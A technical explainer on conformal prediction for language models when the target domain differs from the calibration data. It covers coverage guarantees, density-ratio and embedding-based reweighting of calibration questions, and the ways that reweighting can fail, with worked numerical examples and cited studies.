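# Conformal prediction for language models under domain shift: reweighting calibration data by text similarity, and where it fails

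## Conformal prediction for language models and why a new domain breaks it

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses a predictive model to produce a set of candidate answers instead of one best guess. It makes the sets large enough to contain the correct answer at a rate the user picks in advance, such as 90%. The method requires no retraining or knowledge of the model's internals, only a calibration set of questions with known answers, held out from the model's training data.

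Vladimir Vovk and colleagues set out the mathematical framework for conformal prediction in a 2005 book, but its use on large language models is recent. *Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models*, a review of the field by Ashby, Nguyen and Luo, covered 106 studies up to early 2026 and found no relevant work from before 2023.

Conformal prediction's promised coverage rate holds when the calibration questions and the new questions come from the same population. A model calibrated on computer science questions may fall well short of that rate on business ethics questions. One fix is to give more weight, when computing the cut-off, to calibration questions whose text resembles the new prompts. Whether this can work depends on why the unweighted method fails.

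### Building an answer set

Suppose a language model answers multiple-choice questions with options A to D. The model produces a raw number for each letter, and the softmax function converts the four numbers into probabilities that add up to one. These probabilities can be inaccurate. For example, a model can assign 0.9 to answers that are right only 70% of the time. Conformal prediction does not need the probabilities to be accurate, because it uses the calibration set to measure how high the correct answer's probability tends to be and sets its cut-off accordingly.

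The most widely used version, split conformal prediction, starts from a nonconformity score: a number that is larger the worse a candidate answer fits the model's prediction. The simplest choice is one minus the answer's probability,

s(x, y) = 1 − p(y | x),

where x is the prompt, y a candidate answer and p(y | x) the model's probability for that answer. The literature knows this score as LAC, short for "least ambiguous set-valued classifier".

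Say the calibration set holds nine questions, and the scores of their correct answers, in order of size, are

0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.65, 0.90.

The model gave the right answer a probability of 0.95 on the question with the lowest score and 0.10 on the question with the highest. The new question will have a tenth score, but nobody can compute it without knowing the correct answer. The procedure therefore adds a tenth point at infinity, the worst possible value, and gives each of the ten points a mass of one tenth. The threshold is the smallest value at which the accumulated mass reaches 1 − α, where α is the error rate the user will accept. For α = 0.2, that is the eighth score, 0.65. In general, with n calibration questions, the threshold is the k-th smallest score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up to a whole number.

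The answer set for a new prompt contains every option that scores at or below the threshold, which here means a probability of at least 0.35. If the model assigns 0.50, 0.38, 0.08 and 0.04 to A, B, C and D, the scores are 0.50, 0.62, 0.92 and 0.96, and the set is {A, B}. If it assigns 0.97 to A, the set is {A}. A stricter α = 0.1 raises the threshold to the ninth score, 0.90, so the set includes any option with a probability of at least 0.10. At α = 0.05, nine calibration questions are too few, because the accumulated mass reaches 0.95 only at the point at infinity. The procedure then returns all four options for every prompt, which meets the coverage guarantee but doesn't narrow down the answer.

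LAC produces the smallest sets on average, but Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) point out in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* that it tends to cover hard groups of questions too rarely and easy ones too often. The nine-question example shows how this can happen. If the model spreads its probability as 0.30, 0.28, 0.22 and 0.20, no option reaches the 0.35 threshold and the set is empty, even though a user would want a long list for such an uncertain question.

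*Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage* (2020) introduced an alternative called adaptive prediction sets (APS). APS scores a candidate by sorting the options from most to least likely and adding up the probabilities down to and including the candidate's own. It needs its own threshold, which comes from the APS scores of the same calibration questions. On the evenly spread question, the running totals are 0.30, 0.58, 0.80 and 1.00, so a threshold of 0.90 would keep three options. The full definition multiplies the candidate's own probability by a random number between 0 and 1 before adding it, to break ties, though Angelopoulos and Bates note that practitioners usually skip this. According to *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025), APS tends to spread coverage more evenly over test inputs than other conformal methods.

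### What the guarantee covers

Coverage is the share of prompts whose set contains the correct answer. For split conformal prediction the guarantee is

1 − α ≤ P(the set for a new prompt contains its correct answer) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

The lower bound holds for any score and any model, even a poor one. The upper bound also requires that no two scores tie. Both bounds depend on exchangeability, which means that reordering the n calibration examples and the new example does not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one population are exchangeable, and so are random draws without replacement from a fixed pool, as when a researcher splits a benchmark at random. But Ashby and colleagues call exchangeability a mathematical approximation for natural language, which is sequential.

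The proof assumes that the score function is fixed before anyone looks at the calibration set, so that it treats all n + 1 examples alike. The n + 1 scores are then exchangeable too and, leaving ties aside, the new score is equally likely to hold any rank among them. It therefore falls at or below the threshold, which is the k-th smallest calibration score, with probability k/(n + 1). Since k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up, this probability is at least 1 − α. The set contains the correct answer exactly when that answer's score is at or below the threshold, so the same probability applies to the set. With nine calibration questions and α = 0.2, k is 8 and the probability is 8/10. The proof does not depend on the quality of the model, but a weak model yields larger sets.

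The guaranteed coverage is "marginal", meaning that the probability is an average over prompts. Angelopoulos and Bates give an extreme example in which 90% of people belong to group A and 10% to group B. Prediction sets that always cover group A and never cover group B still achieve the promised 90% coverage.

The coverage guarantee is also an average over draws of the calibration set. With one fixed calibration set, coverage over endless new prompts settles at a number that is not exactly 1 − α. For independent draws without ties, this number follows a Beta distribution with parameters n + 1 − l and l, where l is (n + 1)α rounded down. With nine calibration questions and α = 0.2, the true coverage has roughly a one in five chance of being below 70%. With 1,000 questions and α = 0.1, it typically lies between 88% and 92%, which is why Angelopoulos and Bates suggest a calibration set of about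 that size.

*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) uses the same kind of threshold to remove doubtful claims from a long answer. The system has GPT-4 write an answer, splits it into separate claims, gives each claim a confidence score and deletes those that score below the threshold. In the most promising variant, the score counts how often the claim recurs in five fresh answers to the same question. To calibrate the threshold, people check the claims in a batch of answers. Each answer's nonconformity score is the lowest threshold that removes all its false claims, and the usual quantile of these scores becomes the threshold for new answers. By the same argument from ranks, a filtered answer is free of false claims with probability at least 1 − α. On biographies, filtering raised the share of GPT-4's answers with no false claims from about a quarter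 to about 80%, and kept around half of the claims. One biography of a Canadian journalist lost his date of birth and his award nominations but kept his newspaper career. The guarantee again assumes exchangeable questions, so with a threshold fitted to biographies it doesn't cover other kinds of text, such as legal summaries.

### When the subject changes

The source domain is the population the calibration questions come from, and the target domain is the population the model will serve. Coverage in the target domain is the share of target prompts on which the correct answer scores at or below the threshold. In the nine-question example, that is the share of prompts on which the model gives the correct answer a probability of at least 0.35. This cut-off comes from the source questions, so if the target questions are different, the share need not be close to 80%. The proof no longer applies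 because the new score is no longer equally likely to have any rank.

Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, explain the failure with two groups, one with low scores and one with high scores. When the low-scoring group is over-represented in the calibration data, the threshold is too low for the target. In an invented example, the sets cover 95% of easy questions and 45% of hard ones. Coverage is then 90% on a source with nine easy questions for every hard one, but 70% on a target with equal numbers of each, although the model is no worse on either kind. Adding source questions would not help, because it would only make the estimate of the source's threshold more precise. On an easier target, the sets cover more than intended and are larger than they need to be.

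Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering*, measured how a change of subject affects coverage. To their knowledge, the paper was the first to explore conformal prediction for large language models in classification tasks. They tested the open model LLaMA-13B on 16 of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. They used LAC scores and α = 0.1, split each subject's questions at random into equal halves for calibration and testing, and averaged over 100 such splits. Coverage stayed close to 90% when they calibrated and tested on the same subject. When they calibrated on high school computer science and tested on business ethics, coverage fell to about 83%, so the sets missed the correct answer about 17% of the time instead of the 10% allowed. Coverage deviated less from 90% when both subjects came from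 clinical knowledge, anatomy and high school biology.

LLaMA-13B was so weak that, even when calibrated on business ethics itself, it needed an average of 3.4 of the four options to reach the 90% level. Its error rates are therefore a poor guide to those of current models. The 83% comes from one pair of subjects, picked as an illustration out of 240 possible pairs. A subject could have as few as 100 questions, which would give a figure like this a standard error of three or four percentage points. The fall is consistent with the theory, but its exact size is uncertain.

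Kumar and colleagues describe the three medical and biological subjects as similar in both domain and accuracy, so the experiment does not show which similarity kept coverage near 90%. Weighting calibration questions by text similarity is a sensible repair if the shared subject matter was responsible. If the shared accuracy was responsible, the weighting helps only to the extent that text similarity correlates with accuracy.

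### Three changes behind one drop in coverage

Coverage can fall because the mix of prompts changes, because the correct answer to a given prompt changes, or because the model behaves differently on a given prompt. It is useful to distinguish these causes because their remedies differ.

In the invented example above, hard questions became more common, so the distribution of prompts changed. Statisticians call this covariate shift if the distribution of correct answers for any given prompt stays the same. Angelopoulos and colleagues mention demographic shifts as a typical instance, where some groups are more common in the calibration data than among the people the model later serves.

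The correct answer can change while the prompt stays the same. A new budget can change the right answer to a question about a tax allowance. Two hospitals may follow different guidelines, so their experts would mark different options as correct for the same patient. The old calibration scores then measure how well the model fits answers that no longer count as correct, and comparing the prompts would not reveal this.

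The model's behaviour on a given question changes when a provider updates the model or an operator rewrites the instructions that precede each question. The score depends on the model's probabilities, so these changes also alter the score function, which the proof assumes is the same for the calibration examples and the new one. Kumar and colleagues gave the model one solved example before each question, found that its accuracy depended on which example they chose, and averaged over ten versions to reduce the variation. They also told the model that it was the world's best expert in the question's subject, so in their cross-subject test the wording around the question changed along with the question. An operator can correct for this kind of change with fairly little work by running the old calibration questions through the new set-up and recomputing the threshold, since the known answers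 remain valid.

If the model is frozen and its instructions are fixed, its behaviour on a given prompt does not change in this sense. The model may still be less reliable in the target domain, but only because the prompts there are different, and that difference may or may not show in their text.

### What a user has to work with

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, describe a situation that many users face. They have labelled questions from the source domain and a batch of prompts from the target domain, but no correct answers for the target prompts. The paper's reweighting method is designed for this situation, and on MMLU it gave more reliable coverage than the unweighted procedure.

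Correct answers are often missing because they take a lot of work to collect. Mohri and Hashimoto needed to judge only 150 answers from GPT-4, but they did this themselves after finding extensive errors in earlier work by crowd-workers. A company that opens a service in a new field will usually collect prompts from the first day and reliable labels much later, if at all.

A user can compare the unlabelled prompts with the source questions to see which topics have become more common, and can run the model on the prompts to see how it distributes its probabilities. Without labels, however, the user cannot compute the scores of correct answers in the target domain, and so cannot measure the actual coverage there or check directly whether the correct answers to given prompts have changed.

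## What must stay the same for reweighting to be valid

A user who cannot compute scores in the target domain can try reweighting scores from the source domain instead. If hard questions are five times as common in the target as in the source, each hard calibration question can count five times. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, developed this idea into weighted conformal prediction and proved that it restores the coverage guarantee under covariate shift. Their proof requires certain things to stay the same between the two domains. This requirement is harder to meet when the weights come from an embedding (a list of numbers computed from a text, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together) rather than the full prompt.

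### Weighting by the density ratio

The density ratio of a prompt x is

w(x) = P_tgt(x) / P_src(x),

where P_src(x) and P_tgt(x) are the probabilities of meeting that prompt in the source and in the target domain. Weighted conformal prediction leaves the calibration scores as they are and changes only the mass that each one carries. For a new prompt x, calibration question i gets the mass

w(x_i) / (w(x_1) + … + w(x_n) + w(x)),

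and the point at infinity, which stands for the new prompt's unknown score, gets

w(x) / (w(x_1) + … + w(x_n) + w(x)).

The threshold is again the smallest value at which the accumulated mass reaches 1 − α. If every ratio is 1, each point has a mass of 1/(n + 1) and the procedure is ordinary conformal prediction. Multiplying all the ratios by the same constant does not change the threshold, so the user needs to know them only up to a constant factor.

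Suppose that two-thirds of the source questions are about anatomy and one-third about ethics, that the target reverses these shares, and that nothing else about the prompts changes. The ratio is then 1/2 for anatomy and 2 for ethics. Suppose also that the ethics questions in the previous section's nine-question calibration set are those with scores 0.40, 0.65 and 0.90. The nine ratios add up to 9, and a new ethics prompt adds 2, for a total of 11. Each anatomy question has a mass of 0.5/11, or about 0.05, while each ethics question and the point at infinity have 2/11, or about 0.18. At α = 0.2, the accumulated mass is only 0.64 at the old threshold of 0.65, and it passes 0.8 at the score 0.90. The new threshold of 0.90 admits any option with a probability of at least 0.10, whereas the old one required at least 0.35.

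The threshold can differ from prompt to prompt because the new prompt's ratio enters the calculation. At α = 0.1, the prediction set for the ethics prompt contains all four options, because the mass at infinity (0.18) exceeds the error rate the user accepts. For a new anatomy prompt, the mass at infinity is only about 0.05, and the threshold stays at 0.90.

Uneven weights also make the threshold less precise. A common measure of this is the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here it is 81/13.5 = 6, so the threshold is about as precise as one computed from six equally weighted questions, even though there are nine.

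Tibshirani and colleagues' theorem states that, for a new prompt from the target domain,

P(the set contains the correct answer) ≥ 1 − α.

As in the unweighted case, this holds for any score function and any number of calibration questions, and the probability is an average over prompts and calibration sets. The theorem has no matching upper bound. A single question can hold a large share of the mass, so the accumulated mass can jump far past 1 − α and coverage can be much higher than the user asked for.

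Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, each described by five numbers. They created a shifted test set by resampling the data with known probabilities and repeated the experiment over 5,000 random splits. With a 90% target, unweighted intervals covered 82.2% of the shifted test points on average. Weighting by the true ratio raised this to 90.8%, and weighting by an estimated ratio raised it to 91.0%. Coverage varied more between splits than it did without a shift because the effective sample size was smaller. The resampling guaranteed that the theorem's conditions held, so the experiment confirms the method under those conditions but does not show how often real data meet them.

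### Why the weights restore coverage

The proof starts from a thought experiment in which someone writes the n calibration examples and the new example on cards, with their answers, then shuffles the cards and asks which one holds the new example. If the examples are exchangeable, each card has the same chance, 1/(n + 1), of holding the new example. Under covariate shift, the chances are unequal but can still be computed.

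Take the arrangement in which card i is the new example. Its prompt then comes from the target and all the others come from the source, so the probability of the arrangement is

P_tgt(x_i) P(y_i | x_i) × the product of P_src(x_j) P(y_j | x_j) over all other cards j.

Since P_tgt(x_i) = w(x_i) P_src(x_i), this equals w(x_i) times the product of P_src(x_j) P(y_j | x_j) over all n + 1 cards. That product is the same whichever card is the new one, so it cancels when we divide by the total over the n + 1 possibilities. The chance that card i is the new example is therefore w(x_i) divided by the sum of all the ratios, which is the mass the procedure assigns to it.

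Given the set of n + 1 examples but not their order, the new score is a random draw from their scores, with probabilities equal to the normalized weights. It is therefore at or below the weighted (1 − α) quantile of these scores with probability at least 1 − α. The user cannot compute this quantile because the new score is unknown, but can replace that score with infinity in the calculation. This does not change whether the actual new score lies above the quantile. Averaging over all possible sets of examples gives the theorem.

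Barber and Tibshirani (2025), in *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction*, found that several conformal methods share a pattern. Each treats part of the information about the data as known and assumes a conditional distribution for the data given that part. In weighted conformal prediction, the known part is the set of data points without their order.

### The conditions on the two domains

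The cancellation works only if P(y | x), the distribution of correct answers for a given prompt, is the same in both domains. If it differs, the correct weight for card i has an additional factor, P_tgt(y_i | x_i) / P_src(y_i | x_i), which nobody can estimate without correct answers from the target domain. When the model and instructions are fixed, the score depends only on the prompt and the answer, so if P(y | x) is the same in both domains, the distribution of scores for each prompt is too.

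The theorem also assumes that the density ratio is known. *KMM-CP* (Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun, 2026), a paper on weighted conformal prediction for molecular data, stresses that the guarantee is exact only in that case. With an estimated ratio, coverage depends on the accuracy of the estimate. According to *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024), the standard setting also requires a target distribution that is fixed in advance and does not change in response to the calibration data. A service whose users change their questions in response to its answer sets could break this requirement.

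Finally, every kind of prompt in the target must have some chance of occurring in the source, which is called the overlap condition. If the target includes questions on tax law and the source never does, the ratio for those questions has a zero in the denominator, and the calibration scores provide no information about them.

The theorem still holds when some kinds of prompt are rare in the source but not absent. The sets get larger, though, because a prompt with a very high ratio can push the mass at infinity above α. In *Sketched Calibration for Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift*, Pournaderi (2026) simulated a shift so strong that 500 calibration points were about as informative as one. Weighting by the exact ratio kept average coverage above the 90% target but returned an infinitely wide interval for 37.8% of test points. Laghuvarapu and colleagues propose setting aside the target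 points that the source barely supports and correcting only for the rest, but coverage then applies only to those remaining points.

### From prompts to embeddings

The density ratio of full prompts is unknown, and Lin and colleagues consider it infeasible to estimate because the space of possible texts is so large. They instead use the density ratio of prompt embeddings, P_tgt(z) / P_src(z), where z = h(x) is the embedding of prompt x. The scores still come from the model's response to the full prompt.

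A second advantage of compressing the input, which Pournaderi proves, is that it never increases the ratio's variance over the source. In the simulation above, weights based on a single well-chosen direction in the data reduced the share of infinite intervals from 37.8% to 8.0%, with average coverage of 92.3%.

The proof with the shuffled cards still works if each card shows an embedding and a score instead of a prompt and an answer. The factor that has to cancel is then P(s | z), the distribution of scores at a given embedding. So for reweighting to be valid, **among prompts with the same embedding, the scores of correct answers must have the same distribution in both domains.** Lin and colleagues make this assumption in one of their coverage theorems.

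Covariate shift in the full text does not imply this condition. Prompts that share an embedding can differ in some respect that affects the model's reliability. Call this the hidden type u, and let it be detailed enough that z and u together fix the distribution of the score. In the extreme case, u is the full prompt. For any threshold q,

P(S ≤ q | z) = Σ_u P(u | z) P(S ≤ q | z, u).

Under covariate shift, the last factor is the same in both domains. But P(u | z), the mix of hidden types at a given embedding, can differ between them, and if it does, the sum can differ too.

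Reweighting by embedding has no effect if the previous section's easy and hard questions, covered at 95% and 45%, all have the same embedding. As the share of hard questions rises from 10% to 50%, coverage falls from 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.90 in the source to 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.70 in the target. The embedding is equally common in both domains, so its density ratio is 1, every calibration question keeps the same weight, and the threshold does not move, leaving coverage at 70%. Weights based on the full text would have been 5/9 for easy questions and 5 for hard ones, and they would have raised the threshold.

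Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, so two different prompts rarely have the same embedding. If no two prompts share one, no information is lost and the condition follows from covariate shift in the text, but the ratio is as hard to estimate as before. Any workable estimate has to give nearby embeddings similar weights. In practice, the hidden types that matter are those that the estimated weights don't distinguish, even if their embeddings differ slightly.

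The problem also arises outside conformal prediction. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) shows that covariate shift may no longer hold once some input variables are dropped, and notes that the same can happen with representations designed to look alike in both domains.

### When an embedding is sufficient

The decomposition shows two ways for the condition to hold. One is that the embedding keeps everything that affects the score, so P(S ≤ q | z, u) is the same for every u and the mix of types does not matter. This is hard for a general-purpose sentence embedding to satisfy, because it represents what a text means rather than how well a particular language model answers it.

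The other is that whatever the embedding drops is distributed in the same way in both domains, so that P(u | z) does not change. The full density ratio is the product of two ratios,

w(x) = [P_tgt(z) / P_src(z)] × [P_tgt(x | z) / P_src(x | z)],

and in this case the second one equals 1. The embedding then gives the same weights as the full text, even if it omits features on which the model's reliability depends. Tibshirani and colleagues describe a medical example in which ancestry influences a person's genetic measurements, which in turn influence life expectancy. If only the mix of ancestries changes, and the genetic measurements within each ancestry group keep their distribution, the ratio for ancestry is all that the method needs. A language model service might be in this position if the shares of its subjects changed but the questions within each subject did not.

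Many real cases will satisfy neither condition exactly, so the size of the error matters. At a given embedding, the change in coverage is

Σ_u [P_tgt(u | z) − P_src(u | z)] P(S ≤ q | z, u).

Pournaderi shows that this kind of change is the covariance between how much more common a type has become and how often its scores fall below the threshold, computed over the source prompts with that embedding. In the example with easy and hard questions, the covariance is −0.20, which accounts for the whole loss of coverage. The covariance is zero if the types that became more common are no harder or easier than the others. For example, an embedding that ignores the difference between British and American spelling does no harm if the model handles both equally well, however much the proportions of the two change.

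Pournaderi calls the overall discrepancy leakage. It is the total variation distance between the source and target score distributions at a given embedding, averaged over the target's embeddings. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. If the embedding ratio is known and covariate shift holds in the full input, coverage is at least 1 − α minus the leakage.

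Adding dimensions to an embedding can increase leakage, although an embedding that kept everything would be safer. In one of Pournaderi's examples, the outcome depends on the difference between two features, and both rise by the same amount in the target. If the representation drops both features, the two changes cancel and there is no leakage. If it keeps only one, the changes no longer cancel and leakage appears. If it keeps both, there is again no leakage.

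### Why unlabelled prompts cannot test the condition

Unlabelled target prompts show how common each embedding is in the target, which is needed to compute the weights. But checking the condition requires target labels, because it concerns the scores of correct answers.

More prompts would not make reweighting valid if the embedding misses a feature that affects the scores. Suppose the embedding does not distinguish short questions from long ones, the source contains equal numbers of both, and the target contains only long ones. The model might be reliable on short questions and poor on long ones, or the reverse. Both cases give the same distribution of embeddings and scores in the source and the same distribution of embeddings in the target. Any method that uses only this information must choose its threshold in the same way in both cases, even though coverage on the target differs between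 them.

Pournaderi uses a construction of this kind to prove a lower bound. With leakage Δ, any rule that sets a threshold for a given score from such compressed data has a worst-case coverage error of at least αΔ/(α + Δ), even with unlimited calibration data. At α = 0.1, the theorem covers leakage up to Δ = 0.025, where the bound is two percentage points.

A user who has the full text and suspects that length matters can compare the lengths of source and target prompts, then check on the labelled source questions whether the model does worse on long ones. This works only for differences that the user thinks of. Pournaderi also shows that, if the full density ratio were known, labelled source data would be enough to estimate the leakage that affects a common threshold. But the error bound for that estimate grows with the variance of the full ratio, which is the problem that compression was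 meant to avoid. Both checks are also valid only if the correct answers to a given prompt have not changed.

### Fixed weights and a bounded loss

*Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) takes a different approach that does not require covariate shift. The user gives each calibration example a weight between 0 and 1, with higher weights for examples that seem more likely to resemble the new one. The new example has a weight of 1. Dividing each weight by the total gives the masses m_1, …, m_n for the calibration examples, and the new example's share is placed at infinity. The threshold is the usual weighted quantile. The weights must be fixed in advance, not computed from the data.

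Their theorem bounds the loss of coverage by asking what happens when the new example trades places with a calibration example. If such a trade never altered the joint distribution of the scores, coverage would be at least 1 − α. Each trade that does alter it can reduce coverage by at most the mass of that calibration example times the total variation distance between the joint distributions before and after the trade. For independent examples, this leads to the simpler bound

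coverage ≥ 1 − α − 2 Σ_i m_i d_i,

where d_i is the total variation distance between the score distributions of calibration example i and the new example. If 30% of the mass lies on examples with a distance of 0.1 and the rest on examples with a distance of zero, coverage can fall short by at most six percentage points.

This bound holds for any kind of shift, including one that changes the correct answers, and it does not use a density ratio. If the data turn out to be exchangeable, all the distances are zero and the full guarantee applies, whatever fixed weights the user chose. Weights from an estimated density ratio do not have this guarantee, since they can be uneven even when there is no shift. Setting all the weights to 1 also gives a bound for ordinary conformal prediction, which helps explain why the unweighted method often works under mild shifts.

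In a test on electricity transfers between two Australian states, Barber and colleagues reduced the weight of each observation by 1% for every step back in time. Coverage rose from 85.2% to 89.0% against a 90% target, and the intervals became about 7% wider. When they shuffled the same data to remove the drift, the weights made the intervals only about 2% wider. They could reasonably assume, before looking at any data, that more recent observations were more relevant. Prompts from a new domain have no such order, and weights based on their text are not fixed in advance. When weights depend on the data, the distances in the bound must be conditional on the weights. Lin and colleagues use this extension for their method.

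The approach gives up the exact guarantee that weighted conformal prediction has when the ratio is known and covariate shift holds. Its bound can also be loose. In the example with easy and hard questions, the source and target score distributions are at least 0.2 apart, so with equal weights and a large calibration set the simpler bound guarantees at most 50% coverage, while the actual coverage is 70%. The user could not calculate the 50% figure, because the distances depend on the unknown target scores. Setting all the calibration weights to zero would remove the coverage loss, but would put all the mass at infinity and return every possible answer. Barber and colleagues add that no method can guarantee coverage without further assumptions if the new example comes from a distribution unlike anything in the calibration data.

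## Turning prompt text into calibration weights

To reweight a calibration set, a user must first choose how to represent each prompt as numbers, and then how to turn comparisons between prompts into weights. These choices interact, because a weighting rule that works with ten numbers per prompt can fail with a thousand.

### What each representation registers

The simplest representation is the set of words in the prompt. "Which drug lowers blood pressure?" and "Which drug lowers blood sugar?" share four of their six distinct words, an overlap of 0.67. "Which drug lowers blood pressure?" and "Which medication treats hypertension?" share only one of eight, an overlap of 0.13, although they mean nearly the same thing. Word overlap detects exact terms well, such as the name of a statute or a programming function, and these can identify a domain very clearly. It misses synonyms and ignores word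 order.

A sentence embedding should put two questions about blood pressure close to each other. Common embedding models are MiniLM, which produces 384 numbers per text, MPNet, which produces 768, and E5, whose large version produces 1,024. These models tend to capture the topic of a question better than the details that make it hard. Inserting the word "not" can reverse the correct answer while barely changing the embedding. The most popular version of MiniLM also ignores everything after the first 256 word pieces by default, so if every prompt opens with the same long instructions, the question may be cut off. Embedding the question alone is usually safer.

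Word overlap and sentence embeddings both measure surface similarity, meaning similarity computed from the text without using the model being calibrated. A strong model and a weak one would therefore get the same weights, even if they fail on different questions.

The alternative is to use the model's own hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes at each layer while processing a prompt. These may reflect how the model handles the question as well as what the question is about. However, commercial providers rarely give access to them, and they are large. Even Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model, has 4,096 numbers per token (a word or piece of a word) at each layer. The user also has to pick a layer. Vellore and Jha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers*, used hidden states to build nonconformity scores for the language models BERT and RoBERTa, and found that early and middle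 layers often worked better than the last. They did not test calibration weights, but their result is a reason not to use the last layer by default.

### Typical of the domain or close to the prompt

A domain-level weight, such as the density ratio, measures how typical a calibration question is of the whole batch of target prompts. A local weight measures how close a calibration question is to one test prompt. The two kinds of weight can lead to very different thresholds.

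In the earlier nine-question calibration set, the six anatomy questions each have a density ratio of 1/2. The three ethics questions, with scores of 0.40, 0.65 and 0.90, each have a ratio of 2. At α = 0.2, these domain-level weights set the threshold at 0.90 for both a new anatomy prompt and a new ethics prompt.

Suppose the user instead gives a weight of 1 to calibration questions on the same subject as the new prompt, 0.1 to the others, and 1 to the new prompt itself. For an anatomy prompt, the weights add up to 7.3. The accumulated mass is 0.70 at the score 0.40 and 0.84 at the next score, 0.55, so the threshold is 0.55. For an ethics prompt, the weights add up to 4.6, and all nine calibration questions together hold 0.78 of the mass, so the threshold is infinite and the set contains every option.

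Domain-level weights are meant to give the right coverage on average over the target, and here they make the lists for anatomy prompts longer than necessary. Local weights are meant to give the right coverage for prompts like the current one, but there may be few relevant questions to use. Local weights also stay uneven when the target matches the source, whereas density ratios are then all equal.

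Local weights work from the first target prompt, so there is no need to collect a batch. But the coverage theorem for density ratios does not apply to them, because closeness to one prompt does not estimate how common a question is in the target domain.

### A density ratio from a classifier

The usual way to estimate a density ratio is to train a classifier to tell source prompts from target prompts. Lin and colleagues do this with sentence embeddings. Training the classifier requires only prompts and the domain each one came from, not answers.

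Suppose the training data contain n_src source prompts and n_tgt target prompts. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a prompt with embedding z came from the target is

p(z) = n_tgt P_tgt(z) / (n_tgt P_tgt(z) + n_src P_src(z)).

Dividing p(z) by 1 − p(z) cancels the denominator, and rearranging gives the density ratio,

P_tgt(z) / P_src(z) = [p(z) / (1 − p(z))] × (n_src / n_tgt).

The last factor corrects for the sample sizes. With 3,000 source prompts and 1,000 target prompts, a prompt that is equally common in both domains has p = 0.25, because three out of four such prompts in the training data are from the source. Its odds are 1/3, and multiplying by 3 gives the correct ratio of 1. A prompt with p = 0.6 has odds of 1.5 and a ratio of 4.5.

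The correction does not affect the threshold if every weight includes it, but it matters if the user caps the weights at a fixed value or gives the new prompt a fixed weight, such as 1. It also allows a quick check, because the true density ratio averages exactly 1 over the source, so the corrected weights should average close to 1 there.

### When the classifier separates the domains too well

A classifier that separates the domains almost perfectly gives nearly every source question a probability close to 0 and nearly every target prompt a probability close to 1. Suppose the samples are equally large, and that 999 of 1,000 calibration questions have p = 0.0001 while one has p = 0.5. The 999 questions have a combined weight of about 0.1 and the other has a weight of 1, so a single question largely determines the threshold. A new prompt with p = 0.999 has a weight of 999. More than 99% of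 the mass then sits at infinity, and the procedure returns every possible answer. Lin and colleagues expect this problem when the shift is large and the embedding has hundreds of dimensions, and they replace the new prompt's weight with a regularizer, λ, computed from the calibration weights.

Near-perfect separation may mean that the domains do not overlap, in which case no weighting can help. It may also happen because the prompts have too many dimensions for the size of the sample. With 384 numbers per prompt, a linear classifier can split almost any 385 prompts into any two groups, even if they all come from one population. A classifier can also separate the domains using only irrelevant text, such as instructions around each question that name its subject.

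Predictions on held-out prompts show whether the classifier has merely memorized its training data, because such a classifier does no better than chance on new prompts. The weights should also come from held-out predictions. A classifier tends to be too confident about its own training prompts, so if these include the calibration questions, it pushes their weights too close to zero without doing the same to a new prompt. *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (Lou and Luo, 2026) avoids this by splitting the prompts from each domain in half, using one half to train the classifier and the other for calibration and testing. A user who has source prompts without known answers can train the classifier on those and keep all the labelled questions for calibration.

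With little data, a user can instead split the prompts into five parts and predict each part with a classifier trained on the other four. Every prompt then has a held-out prediction, which removes most of the overconfidence. However, the weights now come from five slightly different classifiers, each trained on part of the calibration set, so guarantees that assume one fixed weight function no longer hold exactly.

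The classifier's probabilities also have to be accurate. A classifier may rank prompts perfectly and still output 0.95 where the true probability is 0.8, which turns odds of 4 into odds of 19. Errors near 1 are the most damaging, since moving from 0.90 to 0.99 multiplies the weight by 11. The standard fix is to adjust the probabilities on held-out prompts so that, of those rated 0.8, about 80% come from the target.

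The opposite failure, weights that are too even, is harder to notice. Lou and Luo produced it with Fashion-MNIST, which has ten classes of clothing images, by resampling the test images to favour those the model was unsure about. Their method adds a safety margin to the threshold so that the error rate should exceed 10% in no more than 5% of trials. The error rate exceeded 10% in 6.5% of trials when the domain classifier used the model's ten class probabilities along with summaries such as their entropy, which measures how spread out they are. This rose to 28.0% of trials when the classifier used only the ten probabilities, compared with 7.0% when the method used the true density ratio.

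The second classifier could not use entropy, even though entropy can be calculated from the ten probabilities it was given. It was a logistic classifier, which relies on a weighted sum of its inputs, and entropy cannot be written as a sum of the probabilities with fixed weights. The effective sample size stayed at about 80% of the number of calibration images, so it did not reveal the problem. A sentence embedding could fail in the same way if it contains signs of difficulty that a simple classifier cannot extract.

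### Matching the two sets of prompts directly

Laghuvarapu and colleagues avoid the classifier by using kernel mean matching, which searches for weights that make the source prompts resemble the target prompts on average. It needs a kernel k, a function that gives a high value to two similar inputs and a low value to two different ones. With n source embeddings z_i and m target embeddings t_j, the method minimizes

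(1/n²) Σ_i Σ_l w_i w_l k(z_i, z_l) − (2/nm) Σ_i Σ_j w_i k(z_i, t_j).

The first sum penalises heavy weights on a cluster of near-duplicates, which would otherwise count the same region several times. The second raises the weights of source prompts that are close to many target prompts. Up to a constant, the expression is the squared distance between the weighted average of the source features and the average of the target features. That distance is called the maximum mean discrepancy. The user also requires the weights to average roughly 1 and sets an upper limit on each, which prevents one question from dominating, as can happen with a classifier.

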